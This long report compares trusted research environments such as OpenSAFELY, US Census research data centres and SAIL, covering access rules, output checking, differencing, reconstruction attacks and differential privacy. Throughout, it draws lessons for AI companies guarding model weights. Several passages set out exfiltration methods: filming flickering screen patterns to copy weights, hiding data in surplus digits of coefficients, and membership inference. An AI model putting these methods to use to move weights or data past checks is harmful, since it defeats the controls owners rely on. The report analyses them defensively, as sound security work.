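Until 2025, researchers could use OpenSAFELY only for work on COVID-19, under Directions (legal instructions) that the health secretary issued in 2020. In June 2025 the health secretary issued new Directions that cover other diseases. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists the permitted uses as research, clinical audit (comparing care with a standard), service evaluation and health surveillance. Projects for policy, planning, commissioning or public health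 are also allowed if the health department, NHS England and a joint committee of the two main GP bodies agree to each one. The new Directions create a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it.

The Directions oblige NHS England to run the service. Under UK data protection law, this obligation is its legal basis for processing the records, so it does not need each patient's consent. GP practices remain legally responsible for the original records. NHS England's *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), a letter of 22 July, told practices to instruct their supplier to make pseudonymised data available. Practices were legally required to do so, but six months later only a little over 80% had agreed to activate the service, according to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026).

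The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced in February that researchers could apply for studies of other diseases. Each project now costs £25,000 a year. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* divides this into £15,000 for using the environment, £8,569 for data supply and administration, and £1,431 for the application. It describes the charge as interim until the true costs are known. In June 2026 the GPs' advisory group supported a study of whether eligibility for the shingles vaccine affects dementia, and in August it considered one on a screening test for bowel cancer.

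The service may struggle to meet demand. In October 2025 NHS England's contract with the Bennett Institute paid for 50 projects a year, and the developers expected more applications than that once projects no longer had to be about COVID-19. The contract was due to expire in November 2026. In January 2026 the team reported that work on the renewal was being sped up to avoid an interruption.

### Objections and replies

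The British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' trade union), the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaign medConfidential had all opposed earlier national schemes for GP data, but they wrote to the health secretary in support of OpenSAFELY. The BMA's support came with conditions. While the extension beyond COVID-19 was still under discussion, the BMA stressed controls on the purposes the data could serve and on how GPs would be involved, according to Healthcare Leader. The final arrangements include both, in the list of permitted uses and the GPs' advisory group.

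Members of the public have different worries. NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026) record an April 2026 discussion of whether to admit commercial users. Panel members noted that the NHS gets no financial return when companies use its data to develop profitable products. NHS England replied that companies must meet security standards and sign an agreement, which addresses misuse but not the lack of financial return.

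The panel also feared that future AI could make it easier to re-identify patients. NHS England replied that the records stay in existing GP systems, with no separate raw dataset, and that full anonymisation would remove too much of the detail that makes them useful. The first point is a good answer for the records themselves, but it does not cover the published results, which people will still be able to analyse with whatever tools they have in ten years' time.

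The developers planned an application form asking researchers whether they wanted to apply the national scheme that lets patients opt out of research, which implies that the opt-out does not apply automatically. The case for including the records of patients who opt out is that they may differ from other patients, so excluding them could distort the findings.

Some researchers object to the rule on open code because rivals could use their work before they get credit for it. OpenSAFELY therefore lets them keep code private until they publish, expects the team that built a tool to have the chance to be first author, and asks everyone who reuses code to acknowledge its source. The delay protects careers, but it also prevents the public from reading the code during the months when misuse would be easiest to stop.

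## Census research data centres and UK trusted research environments

The US Census Bureau and the main British operators of trusted research environments (TREs) let approved researchers view the real records, which users of LISSY and OpenSAFELY can't do. These operators concentrate on vetting applicants and checking results before release.

### Joining an American research data centre

The first research data centre outside the Census Bureau's headquarters opened in 1994 in the Bureau's Boston office, according to the centre's web page, *Boston*. The National Science Foundation funded it as a pilot, with a grant that the Census Bureau dates to February of that year. Wayne Gray (2020), of the Boston centre, counted six new locations between 1998 and 2004, eight in the next ten years and fifteen between 2015 and 2020. About 700 researchers were working on more than 200 projects when the twentieth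 centre opened, in Wisconsin (Census Bureau 2015). The Census Bureau was running 37 centres by February 2026, according to its page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. The centres' longer name, with "Federal Statistical", dates from the period when health, labour and other agencies began to offer their records through them.

Universities and Federal Reserve Banks host most of the Census research data centres. The hosts pay to build, equip and staff them, and recover part of the cost through fees, according to the Census Bureau. The Bureau keeps the records on its own servers in Bowie, Maryland, and no data is stored at the centres.

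American law allows the Census Bureau to swear in outsiders only to help with its own work. A project that uses census records therefore has to benefit the Bureau's data programmes, for example by improving a survey. *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the Bureau's guide for users, states that nobody has a right to admission. Researchers may use only the datasets in their approved proposal, and the Bureau allows at most two expansions of a project's scope. It withholds their final results until they have reported how the project helped the Bureau.

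A researcher needs Special Sworn Status before she can log in, and this status makes her subject to the same penalties as Census Bureau employees. *Census Bureau Data* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists a background investigation and fingerprinting among the requirements. She must also have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. Her oath of confidentiality binds her for life, and she must repeat security training every year.

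Since December 2022, applicants to the 16 federal statistical agencies have used a single web form. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the scheme, counted 317 applications in 2025 in its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Reviews averaged 53 days for one agency and 129 days for several, within the limits of 84 and 168 days. Applications that also needed approval from outside the scheme, such as from a state government, have averaged 196 days since 2022. A researcher who wants records from two agencies can therefore expect to wait about four months for approval, before the background check and the research. Afterwards, she should allow at least six weeks for the Bureau to check her results.

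### Staff cuts in 2025 and a new rule in 2026

Most federal statistical agencies lost 20% to 30% of their staff in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *‘Bedrock’ federal data sets are disappearing, as statistical agencies face upheaval* (2025). Four of the 16 agencies stopped or postponed some of their work on applications that year. According to NCSES, the education and behavioural health agencies lacked the staff to review new proposals, although the behavioural health agency planned to resume in January 2026. NCSES also reports that a freeze on human resources work kept the tax agency's statistics division from starting the personnel agreements under which it admits researchers, so even projects it had approved in 2024 could not begin. Some reviews at the paused agencies ran past the legal limits, although the averages do not show this.

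The Bureau of Labor Statistics went furthest, suspending access in July 2025 to all but six of its restricted datasets and cancelling most of the projects that were using the others. Those six account for about 80% of applications for its data, which limited the number of people affected. Still, researchers lost work in progress through no fault of their own. An owner that keeps its records in one place can cut off access overnight, whereas it would struggle to recall hundreds of downloaded copies. An AI company would want the same power over its checkpoints, but its researchers would also risk losing work if it used that power.

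In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), on statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order restricts noise infusion, which means adding small random amounts to published figures. Outside researchers at the centres are largely exempt. They may use other methods of protection if they add a disclaimer that their views are their own, as the Bureau explains in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

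The exemption matters because the centres often require researchers to add noise to estimates for small areas. A researcher may therefore be able to publish a detailed local figure that the Bureau could no longer put in its own official tables. Brookings' *What's the noise*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports warnings that agencies may have to publish less detail if they cannot add noise. If they publish less, more researchers will probably apply to see the records themselves.

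### In the room and at home

A researcher enters a centre with a badge and works at a thin client, as users of the ONS laboratory did. She has no e-mail or internet, and she may not bring in a laptop or a memory stick. Security cameras cover the room, and Bureau staff log and monitor what she does on the server, according to *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. Staff have to load any code or outside data she wants to bring in.

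Researchers may not take handwritten notes out of the room, and every printout carries a watermark. They may not discuss unreleased results with a colleague outside, even to say whether an effect was positive or negative. Telling someone that a particular firm appears in the data also counts as a disclosure.

The rules on phones are looser. According to the Bureau's website in September 2025, researchers could have phones in the room only for emergencies, but the February 2026 handbook lets them keep a phone with them and play music they have already downloaded. Most phones have a camera, so the Bureau relies on its own cameras and researchers' oaths to stop them from photographing the screen.

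Results are e-mailed out after a centre administrator and a disclosure officer approve them. Researchers can use a quicker route if they need only the sign and statistical significance of their estimates. Large requests receive extra review, and splitting one into several small requests doesn't avoid it because the Bureau adds up all the output from a project.

Some researchers can now work from home, but their first project has to begin in a centre. Under the rules in *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and NCSES allow remote work on most or all of their data. Six other partners, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, do not. If a project uses any ineligible dataset, all of its work must be done in a centre. Home workers must choose one workspace, let an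 administrator inspect it by video at least once a year, and keep phones and other computers out of it. The phone rule is stricter than in the centres, which makes sense because no camera monitors people working at home.

A remote desktop blocks copying and downloading, but it still sends images to the user's screen, and Culnane and colleagues warned that the user could record them. Model weights are also at risk, because a program could display them as a pattern for a camera to film. If the pattern consisted of black and white squares, each four pixels wide, on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each image would carry about 16 kilobytes. At ten images a second, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take ten days.

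Under JoSuA's daily cap, the same theft would take more than five years. An AI company that gives its staff remote desktops would need a similar limit on what their programs can display, or monitoring that could detect squares flickering on a screen for ten days.

### Why operators let researchers see the rows

Records that people and firms fill in by hand contain errors nobody can list in advance. Suppose a factory enters its sales in dollars on a form that asks for thousands of dollars. Its recorded sales will be a thousand times too high and may distort the average for its industry. A researcher with live access can sort the file by sales per worker, see the factory at the top, compare its entry with the previous year's and correct it. Under job submission, she would have to suspect the error first, write code to search for it, and decide what to do without seeing the row.

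Linking two files raises similar difficulties. A program may match "J. Smith Ltd" with "John Smith Holdings", and somebody has to look at a sample of such pairs to judge whether they match. The Census Bureau has set up a shared library of code at its centres, partly to save projects from repeatedly cleaning and linking the same files.

Live access also reduces the work that exploration creates for the people who check results. The Bureau lets researchers produce as many intermediate tables as they like inside the environment but strongly discourages requests to release them. Preliminary tables take up reviewers' time and often rest on slightly different samples, which increases the risk of disclosure. A researcher at a centre may therefore fit a hundred models and ask for the release of three. JoSuA's internal mode and OpenSAFELY's Airlock save reviewers' time in the same way.

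The same freedom makes it easier for researchers to change an analysis until it gives the result they want, and few outsiders will know how many models they tried. A user with live access can also look up a neighbour or a competitor. The Census Bureau tells users that casual browsing is illegal, but the software will not necessarily stop them, so the Bureau has to rely on logs and on users to obey the rule.

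### Accreditation and remote desktops in the UK

British operators ask less of researchers than the US Census Bureau, which requires an oath and fingerprints. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, formerly the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. To use it, researchers must be accredited under the Digital Economy Act 2017. They need a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years' experience of quantitative research. They must also take a course on handling confidential data, pass the test at the end, and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years. A separate panel, overseen by the UK Statistics Authority, decides whether each project serves the public good.

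Accredited researchers can use an ONS safe room or the SafePod Network. If their employer has signed an agreement with ONS about the security of the employer's computers, they can also work from their own office or home, and many do. The agreement makes the employer a party to the arrangement, much as IAB's contracts do in Germany.

SecureLab, which the UK Data Service runs from the University of Essex, also gives researchers a remote desktop. A user sees the files and the usual statistical packages on her screen but can't download, print or copy anything to her own machine. SecureLab's staff check any table before she can take it out.

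Swansea University's SAIL Databank holds linked health and other records about the population of Wales. Data providers split each dataset before it reaches SAIL, which reduces the harm a dishonest insider could do. A hospital, for example, sends names, addresses and NHS numbers to the Welsh NHS's digital body and only the clinical details to Swansea. The digital body replaces each person's identity with a code and passes only the codes to Swansea, which joins them to the clinical details and encrypts the codes again. Neither Swansea nor the digital body has both the names and the clinical details.

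An independent panel that includes members of the public reviews each proposal to use SAIL data, and successful applicants work through a remote desktop. Separating identifying details from health records does not stop a researcher recognising someone from an unusual combination of illnesses, so SAIL still has to check results before releasing them.

An AI company could borrow the idea of dividing a secret between two teams, for instance by giving one the encrypted checkpoint and the other the key. This would not protect the weights while the model is running, because the computers running it need them decrypted.

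### The Goldacre review and NHS policy

For years NHS bodies sent extracts of pseudonymised patient records to universities and companies, which kept them on their own computers. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at Oxford, recommended that this stop being the normal practice in *Better, Broader, Safer* (2022), a review that the health secretary had commissioned. He argued, as OpenSAFELY's guide does, that pseudonymisation does little to protect patients. He also described researchers losing time to overlapping permissions from many bodies. His 185 recommendations included that the NHS build a small number of TREs and make them the normal place for analysing patient records.

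Goldacre directs the Bennett Institute, so he was recommending the kind of system his own team had built. But HDR UK had reached much the same view about TREs two years earlier, and the government accepted that view. Its June 2022 strategy, *Data Saves Lives*, committed the NHS to "secure data environments", the government's name for TREs. Guidelines published that September made them the default route to NHS data for research, with limited exceptions.

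The NHS then set up one national environment and eleven regional ones, more than the small number Goldacre had in mind. Each needs its own staff for security and for checking results, and a researcher whose study crosses regions may have to deal with several. Cathie Sudlow's review of the UK's health data, published in November 2024, still found approvals slow and fragmented. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome, a health research charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service that would give researchers a single point of access.

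Delays in the NHS and the American agencies have come mostly from people reviewing proposals and granting permissions, and less from computing. An AI company could approve its own researchers' projects in a day if it assigned someone to do it, since they would all have the same employer. Approving outside researchers would take longer because their employers and lawyers would also have to agree.

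### Which protections depend on the user

Against a researcher who memorises what she has seen, operators rely on the law and on her wish to keep her career.

The Census Bureau tells its researchers that wrongful disclosure can bring up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The statute sets a fine of $5,000. The Bureau treats a general law on federal fines as having raised it, while the Congressional Research Service says only that the higher limit may apply. In Britain, unlawful disclosure under the Digital Economy Act can lead to two years in prison.

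Prosecution is a clumsy response to a careless e-mail, so the Census Bureau has a graded scheme for people who release results without approval, even when the results would have passed review:

| Breach | Consequence for the researcher | Who receives a letter |
|---|---|---|
| First | Suspension from the centres | Her supervisor, such as a head of department |
| Second | One-year ban on new projects | The head of her institution |
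| Third | Loss of sworn status and a lifetime ban | The head of her institution |

If a researcher's mistake was accidental, and especially if she reported it herself, the Bureau may choose not to involve her supervisor in a first case. If a release does reveal confidential information, the Bureau immediately suspends her sworn status, and she may be prosecuted. Two confirmed breaches in twelve months can close the whole centre, which gives her colleagues and the host university a reason to watch for carelessness.

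These penalties suit the people who normally apply. An economist who loses access to census records may lose the subject she planned to study for the next ten years, and a letter to her university's president could end her prospects there. The residence rule probably also helps, since the Bureau can check the background of someone who has lived in the country and a prosecutor can find her after a breach.

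None of this deters a thief who has stolen her password, and it does little to deter someone who plans to leave the country or someone a foreign government has offered to look after. The thin client, the logs and the check on results would have to stop them.

American law already punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft benefits a foreign government, so an AI company doesn't need an oath to threaten its staff with prison. But a stolen model may be worth far more to the thief than an income record, and the maximum sentence is only two or three times as long as for disclosing census data. The Census Bureau's graded scheme may be more useful to an AI company than the Bureau's prison terms. The company could suspend anyone who moves results out without review, even if the results are harmless, and treat people who report themselves more leniently.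 It would have to apply the rule to its most valuable researchers too, and a competitor might hire them the next day.

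## How research outputs are checked, and how well checking works

Output checkers decide whether a result may leave the secure environment. They usually work from the result, the counts the researcher supplies with it, and the researcher's explanation of what it shows. Most of their rules exist to stop a reader working back from a published number to one person or firm.

### Tables

The most common rule is a minimum count. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) reports that ACRO, a free program that checks results automatically, by default fails any table cell with fewer than ten people in it. OpenSAFELY hides counts of seven or fewer and rounds the rest. It used to hide counts of five or fewer and round to the nearest five, but it raised the limit because a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7, according to its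 *Updated disclosure control guidance*. If researchers round to the nearest five under the new limit, the smallest published figure is 10, which can mean anything from 8 to 12.

Researchers must round counts before calculating anything else from them, because an exact percentage can reveal an exact count. For example, if a group's size is rounded to 20 but the percentage with a disease is given as 36.8%, the true figures can only be 7 out of 19.

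A minimum count does not protect a total when one contributor is much larger than the rest. Suppose twelve firms in a town have combined sales of £100 million. The largest sells £80 million, the next £15 million and the other ten £5 million between them. The total meets a minimum of ten firms, but the second firm can subtract its own sales and learn that the largest sells at most £85 million, which is only 6% above the true figure.

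Checkers call this problem dominance and have two tests for it. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistical office, defines both. Under the p% rule, the contributions from the third largest down must add up to at least p% of the largest. ACRO sets p at 10, so the cell fails, because £5 million is less than 10% of £80 million. Under the N,K rule, the largest N contributors must account for less than K% of the total. ACRO's limit is 90% for the top two, and here they account for 95%, so the cell fails this test too. The report adds that checkers can hardly ever see dominance in a printed total, because it depends on the individual values, and that researchers often ignore it.

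Percentages of 0% or 100% can also reveal something about everyone in a group. If all the students in a survey have tried cannabis, anyone who knows that a particular student took part learns that he has too. But a ban on every 0% and 100% would block harmless facts, such as that no 16-year-olds hold degrees. Researchers could also get round the ban by accident. A researcher who is not allowed to write that 0% of a group went to college might write that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% with school qualifications only, which reveals the same thing.

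### Regressions, graphs and log files

A regression estimates how one quantity changes with others. Checkers treat its coefficients as safe in most cases, because each one summarises the whole sample. They mainly check that the sample is large enough for the model. ACRO requires at least ten more observations than coefficients (ten residual degrees of freedom). If a model had as many coefficients as people, it could fit everyone exactly, and a reader who knew someone's characteristics could calculate that person's value for the quantity being predicted. Coefficients are also unsafe when all the explanatory variables are categories and the model includes every combination of them, because the coefficients are then equivalent to a table of averages.

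Ritchie and others have sorted statistics into 14 classes, so that a checker can learn one set of rules for each class. Histograms, pie charts and scatter plots are in the same class as frequency tables, so the checker needs the counts behind them. HBS, which gives researchers access to health data in Northern Ireland, requires those counts as tables and accepts a graph only as a flat file with no embedded data (HBS 2026). It prefers researchers to export the counts and draw the graph elsewhere.

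Log files mix results with warnings and code, so a checker may overlook a number in them. OpenSAFELY used to release logs but now does so only in exceptional cases, and researchers must save their results separately. It also restricts web pages because they can contain hidden code.

### Fixed rules and judgement

A fixed threshold of ten blocks a count of nine whatever the table describes. Most British TREs instead use a principles-based approach, in which the limit is a starting point and a researcher may ask for an exception by showing that the result discloses nothing, that it is important and that the case is unusual. Preen and colleagues give the example of a table showing that nobody born without a certain organ developed cancer in it. A rule against zeros would block the table, although it reveals nothing.

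*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, argues that services with fixed rules still make informal exceptions, so they need trained staff too, and their researchers may be treated unequally without knowing why. Fixed rules may therefore save less on training than they seem to.

Statistics Denmark's *Output checking* notes that a checker can misjudge a result by releasing a disclosive one or blocking a safe one. Green and colleagues warn that checkers have reason to be over-cautious, which deprives the public of useful findings and is hard to monitor.

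Some services, including OpenSAFELY, also ask checkers whether a result falls within the approved project. Green and colleagues doubt that this works. They know of two cases in which researchers submitted results outside their project, both on obviously different subjects. They argue that in a study of low pay, a checker could hardly object to any figure on housing, commuting or training.

### Two checkers at OpenSAFELY

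After a researcher checks her own results, two OpenSAFELY checkers independently mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If they want a change, they explain it and the researcher resubmits the file. They reject the kinds of results that OpenSAFELY does not release, such as some figures for individual GP practices.

Current and former checkers include staff of Bristol University and of the two institutions that built the platform. They are experienced data scientists but must still take a course and pass an exam, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe*. A group at the University of the West of England teaches the course. Staff there also wrote the 2020 report and the 2024 guide and developed ACRO, so much of the expert opinion on checking comes from one university.

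The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) has the best published figures on workload. Between July 2021 and October 2022 the service received 447 requests, and the monthly number rose from under ten to over 40. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers replied to 91% within seven days and to 49% within two, although the reply could be a request for changes. Of 75 reviews that checkers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% less than half an hour. At 40 requests a month, two checkers each spending half an hour per request would work a total of only 40 hours a month.

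Researchers wait much longer than the checking takes. OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days, and HBS allows up to 20 for most final results. Green and colleagues advise against such long targets because response times tend to lengthen to match them.

An AI company would have far more results to check. If 100 researchers each ran 20 experiments a day and two checkers each spent ten minutes on every result, the company would need more than 80 full-time checkers. Green and colleagues mention that a few data services reduce the work by checking a random sample of results or limiting how much researchers can take out, but they say nobody knows how effective these methods are. For model weights, at least, the effect of a limit on volume is easy to calculate.

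### What software can check

ACRO grew out of a prototype for the EU's statistical office. A British project called SACRO then developed it and added a viewer for checkers. A researcher types "acro" before her usual command, and the program produces the table and marks each cell as acceptable or with the name of the test it failed. She can have the failed cells blanked out or ask for an exception. The checker later sees the table, the test results and her reasons for any exception together.

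ACRO works on the records themselves, so it can test for dominance. It also does the counting for checkers, but a pass means only that the result met a minimum standard. It does not check for differencing between releases, and it covers only a few kinds of graph. A person must check other files and judge any exceptions. In Preen and colleagues' demonstration, the researcher's reason for an exception is "Trust me, I'm a professor!", and the program simply records it.

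Green and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that such tools were not yet in operation, but they expected software to replace one of the two checkers for routine results. A paper by Preen and colleagues, since revised, lists Public Health Scotland and Wales's SAIL Databank among the organisations deploying ACRO.

### How often checkers are wrong

Very little has been published on how well output checking works. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) asked trusted research environments to monitor the error rates of people and software. A year later, Green and colleagues still found little evidence or agreement on what services should measure.

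One measure they suggest is the number of faulty outputs that one checker misses and another catches. Any service with two independent checkers could use it to estimate how many faults both miss. Suppose one checker finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second checker found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so the second checker's 15 are probably about 60% of all the faults. That makes about 25 in total, of which the two found 23 and missed about two. The estimate will be too low if both checkers tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they took the same course.

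OpenSAFELY does publish the reasons why outputs fail. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives approximate shares of rejected outputs, without the overall rejection rate:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded, or rounded too late | 30% |
| Not enough explanation | 25% |
| Low counts not properly hidden | 20% |
| Underlying data missing | 10% |
| File type not allowed | 10% |

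About half of the rejections involve a fault in the protection, and another third happen because checkers lack the information to judge. All these researchers had completed training, but some described a correct method for hiding low counts and then applied it wrongly, so checkers can't rely on the method described on the form.

The errors may do little harm. SACRO rates outputs as the lowest risk of the Five Safes, and Green and colleagues found little evidence that a breach through a research output would have a very high impact. But services that do not measure their errors are also unlikely to notice the consequences.

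### Trained models as outputs

A researcher who trains a machine-learning model on patient records may want to take the model out of the TRE so that others can test or use it. The weights are then an output, and the TRE has to decide whether they reveal anything about the patients. An AI company, by contrast, wants to keep the weights inside, regardless of what they contain.

Output checkers can't inspect a model's weights the way they inspect a table. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reported that TREs had no mature processes or tools for checking trained models and depended on manual checks that were "likely not fit for purpose". GRAIMATTER, a project that ran from January to August 2022, aimed to fill this gap. Its recommendations appeared in the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022) from DARE UK, the programme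 that funded it.

Green and colleagues report that, after GRAIMATTER and SACRO, specialists agree on which models are definitely safe and which are definitely unsafe, but most models probably fall in between. The risk also depends on how people will use the model, because someone who can send it only a limited number of monitored queries learns less than someone who can query it without limit. Their guide therefore advises researchers to discuss the model and its intended use with a specialist early in the project, and services without a specialist to seek help from a service that has one.

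SACRO's developers also produced software for checking models, described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). It assesses a model before training, which can spare researchers from training one that the TRE would never release. After training, it attacks the model to see what information leaks. A common attack is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If everyone in the data had the same disease, a correct guess reveals that person's diagnosis. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) applies a staged assessment to models that classify cases through a series of simple tests. Another framework, RELEASE-AI, followed in September 2025 and covers disclosure risks throughout a model's development and use.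 A practical guide for TREs came a few weeks later.

Finland's health data authority, Findata, relies more on documents. It asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model and how they will use it, and attack testing is only one of the topics.

The most recent criticism, from Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, is that an attack can fail either because the model is safe or because the attack is weak. They imagine a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On a model trained on 1,000 records, it will wrongly flag about one, and in about one run in fifty it will wrongly flag four or more. If two or three patients really were exposed, their flags could easily be mistaken for false alarms.

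This is a serious gap under the draft guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities published in July 2026, which treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual. A good average result is therefore not enough. A TRE also can't recall released weights after somebody invents a better attack.

Brännvall and colleagues propose that testers first try each attack on models with known leaks, then report how much leakage the attack can detect and the results for the most exposed records. Their position paper has no experiments, but the proposal is sensible and would work for human checkers too. A service could add outputs with known faults to the queue and count how many the checkers miss. Training with differential privacy offers a guarantee against any attack, but makes the model less accurate.

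### The honest analyst

Nearly all these rules guard against mistakes. Green and colleagues state the assumptions behind them: researchers do not falsify results to extract data, do not hide information in their files, and tell the truth when they ask for an exception. They consider each assumption reasonable and well supported, which fits vetted academics with careers to lose.

A dishonest researcher could hide records in the last digits of her estimates. A table of 1,000 coefficients, each with twelve more digits than any reader needs, has room for about 5 kilobytes, or the answers of 50 people at 100 bytes each. Checkers would probably approve the table because it would have plenty of degrees of freedom and no small counts. A thief would need 28 million such tables to take out a 140-gigabyte model. Rounding every estimate to three significant digits would remove most of the hiding space,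 with almost no loss to honest researchers.

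## What released outputs reveal in theory

An output checker can approve two honest, correct results that together reveal one person's pay. Suppose one table gives the total pay of the 20 people in a firm's research department as £812,000, and another gives £771,000 for the 19 of them who work full time. Both tables satisfy a rule that each group must contain at least 10 people. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the only part-time worker earns £41,000, and her colleagues know who she is.

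Subtracting one released total from another can reveal a single person's value, which statisticians call differencing. Averages work as well as totals if the reader knows the group sizes. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) gives the example of a village where 16 people earn £49,125 on average. The researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and gets an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying by the group sizes gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the missing person earned £300,000. Dropping an outlier is ordinary statistical practice, so honest researchers produce such pairs by accident.

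The two results can also come from different people, years apart. The total for 20 might appear in a 2026 paper on pay, and the total for 19 in a 2031 paper on training whose author left out the one person with no recorded qualifications. Each checker would have seen a single harmless total. Wood, Altman and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Designing Access with Differential Privacy*, involving two professors at one university. In March, one writes that 202 of the 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. In April, the other, unaware of the first article, writes that 201 of 3,004 do. A student who reads both articles works out that someone from a rich family has left, and finds out who by asking around.

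*Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review for Britain's Higher Education Statistics Agency, calls differencing the biggest problem in the field and one without a solution. A service could compare each new file with every earlier one, but some secrets appear only when a reader combines three results. For example, subtracting the totals for 20 men and 19 women from the total for 40 staff leaves the one person whose sex is not on record. Checking one more file against the 5,000 or so that OpenSAFELY's early projects released, and against every pair of them, would take about 12.5 million comparisons. A computer might manage that, but it can't compare a table with those that people will request later, or with figures the firm itself publishes.

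Most services rely on a minimum count instead. The HESA review finds no statistical reason for any minimum above three, which is enough to stop one member of a group from working out another's value. The argument for a minimum of ten is that it reduces the risk of differencing. Ritchie (2022) traces this argument to a now-lost analysis of randomly generated data, done by the ONS Virtual Microdata Laboratory in the early 2000s. The analysis suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very quickly once the minimum rises above five or six. Random data may understate the risk because researchers routinely create groups that differ by one person when they drop outliers and missing values.

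Rounding, as in Statistics Canada's tables, and random noise protect better. But if the system draws new noise for each request, a user can request the same table 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the error to about a tenth. Cell-key adjustment prevents this by giving every record a fixed random number and calculating each cell's noise from the random numbers of its records, so the same group always gets the same noise. The HESA review rates this method "excellent" against differencing. Still, a theorem from 2003 limits the protection that a small amount of noise can give, however the system generates it.

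### Reconstruction from many approximate answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, two computer scientists, proved in 2003 that small errors do not protect a database that answers enough questions. Suppose it covers n people and holds one secret about each, written xᵢ, which is 1 if person i has a certain disease and 0 if not. The attacker names any group S and asks how many people in it have the disease. The database returns an answer a(S) that may be wrong by up to E:

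|a(S) − Σ xᵢ| ≤ E, adding up xᵢ over everyone in S.

If the attacker gets an answer for every possible group, she can produce a list of who has the disease that is wrong about at most 4E people. She searches for any list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. The true count for the group of people without the disease is 0, so the answer for that group was at most E, and a list that fits the answer can mark at most 2E of them as ill. By the same reasoning, the list can miss at most 2E of the people who are ill.

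Rounding to the nearest five, as OpenSAFELY does, changes a count by at most 2. If a service answered, with that rounding, every such question about 100 patients, the attacker's list would be correct for at least 92 of them. But 100 people can form about 10³⁰ groups, so nobody could ask all the questions.

Dinur and Nissim's second result is more practical. If the noise is much smaller than √n, an ordinary computer can recover the secret of nearly everyone from the answers to somewhat more than n questions about random groups. Later proofs reduced the number of questions to about n. The threshold is √n because errors partly cancel. If a false list is wrong about a tenth of the people, some of its errors in a random group add to the count and others subtract from it, typically leaving a gap of the order of √n. Smaller noise can't hide that gap, so the answers soon rule out the false list.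 For a million people, √n is 1,000. An error of 50 in a count of 500,000 would therefore give no lasting protection against someone who could ask a few million questions, even though it seems like a reasonable loss of accuracy in exchange for confidentiality.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary of such results, that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". Researchers in a TRE, however, publish tables by age, sex and region rather than counts for random groups, and an attacker has to know which people belong in each cell. These limits make reconstruction harder but not impossible, and US Census Bureau staff have since reconstructed records from the Bureau's own published tables.

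### Differential privacy and its running total

Differential privacy is a standard that a method of releasing results can meet. The method has to be random, and its results must be almost as likely whether or not any one person is in the data. In symbols, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set of possible results R,

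Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Including a person's data can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times at ε = 10, where the guarantee is very weak. Exact results and results rounded to the nearest five can't meet the standard, because neither involves randomness.

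To release a total, the owner usually adds random noise whose average size is the most that one person can contribute, divided by ε. One person adds at most 1 to a count, so at ε = 0.1 the count will be off by 10 on average. For a pay total, if the owner caps each salary at £100,000 and sets ε = 1, the noise averages £100,000 in size. A reader who subtracts the noisy total for 19 people from the noisy total for 20 will get £41,000 plus or minus about £150,000, so she learns almost nothing about the part-time worker's pay. But the department's total is also off by about an eighth. For 20,000 people on the same average pay, the same noise would be only about 0.01% of the total, so the method suits large groups much better than small ones.

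The losses from separate releases add up. If the owner releases the two pay totals at ε = 1 each, the pair satisfies the definition at ε = 2, and in general

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

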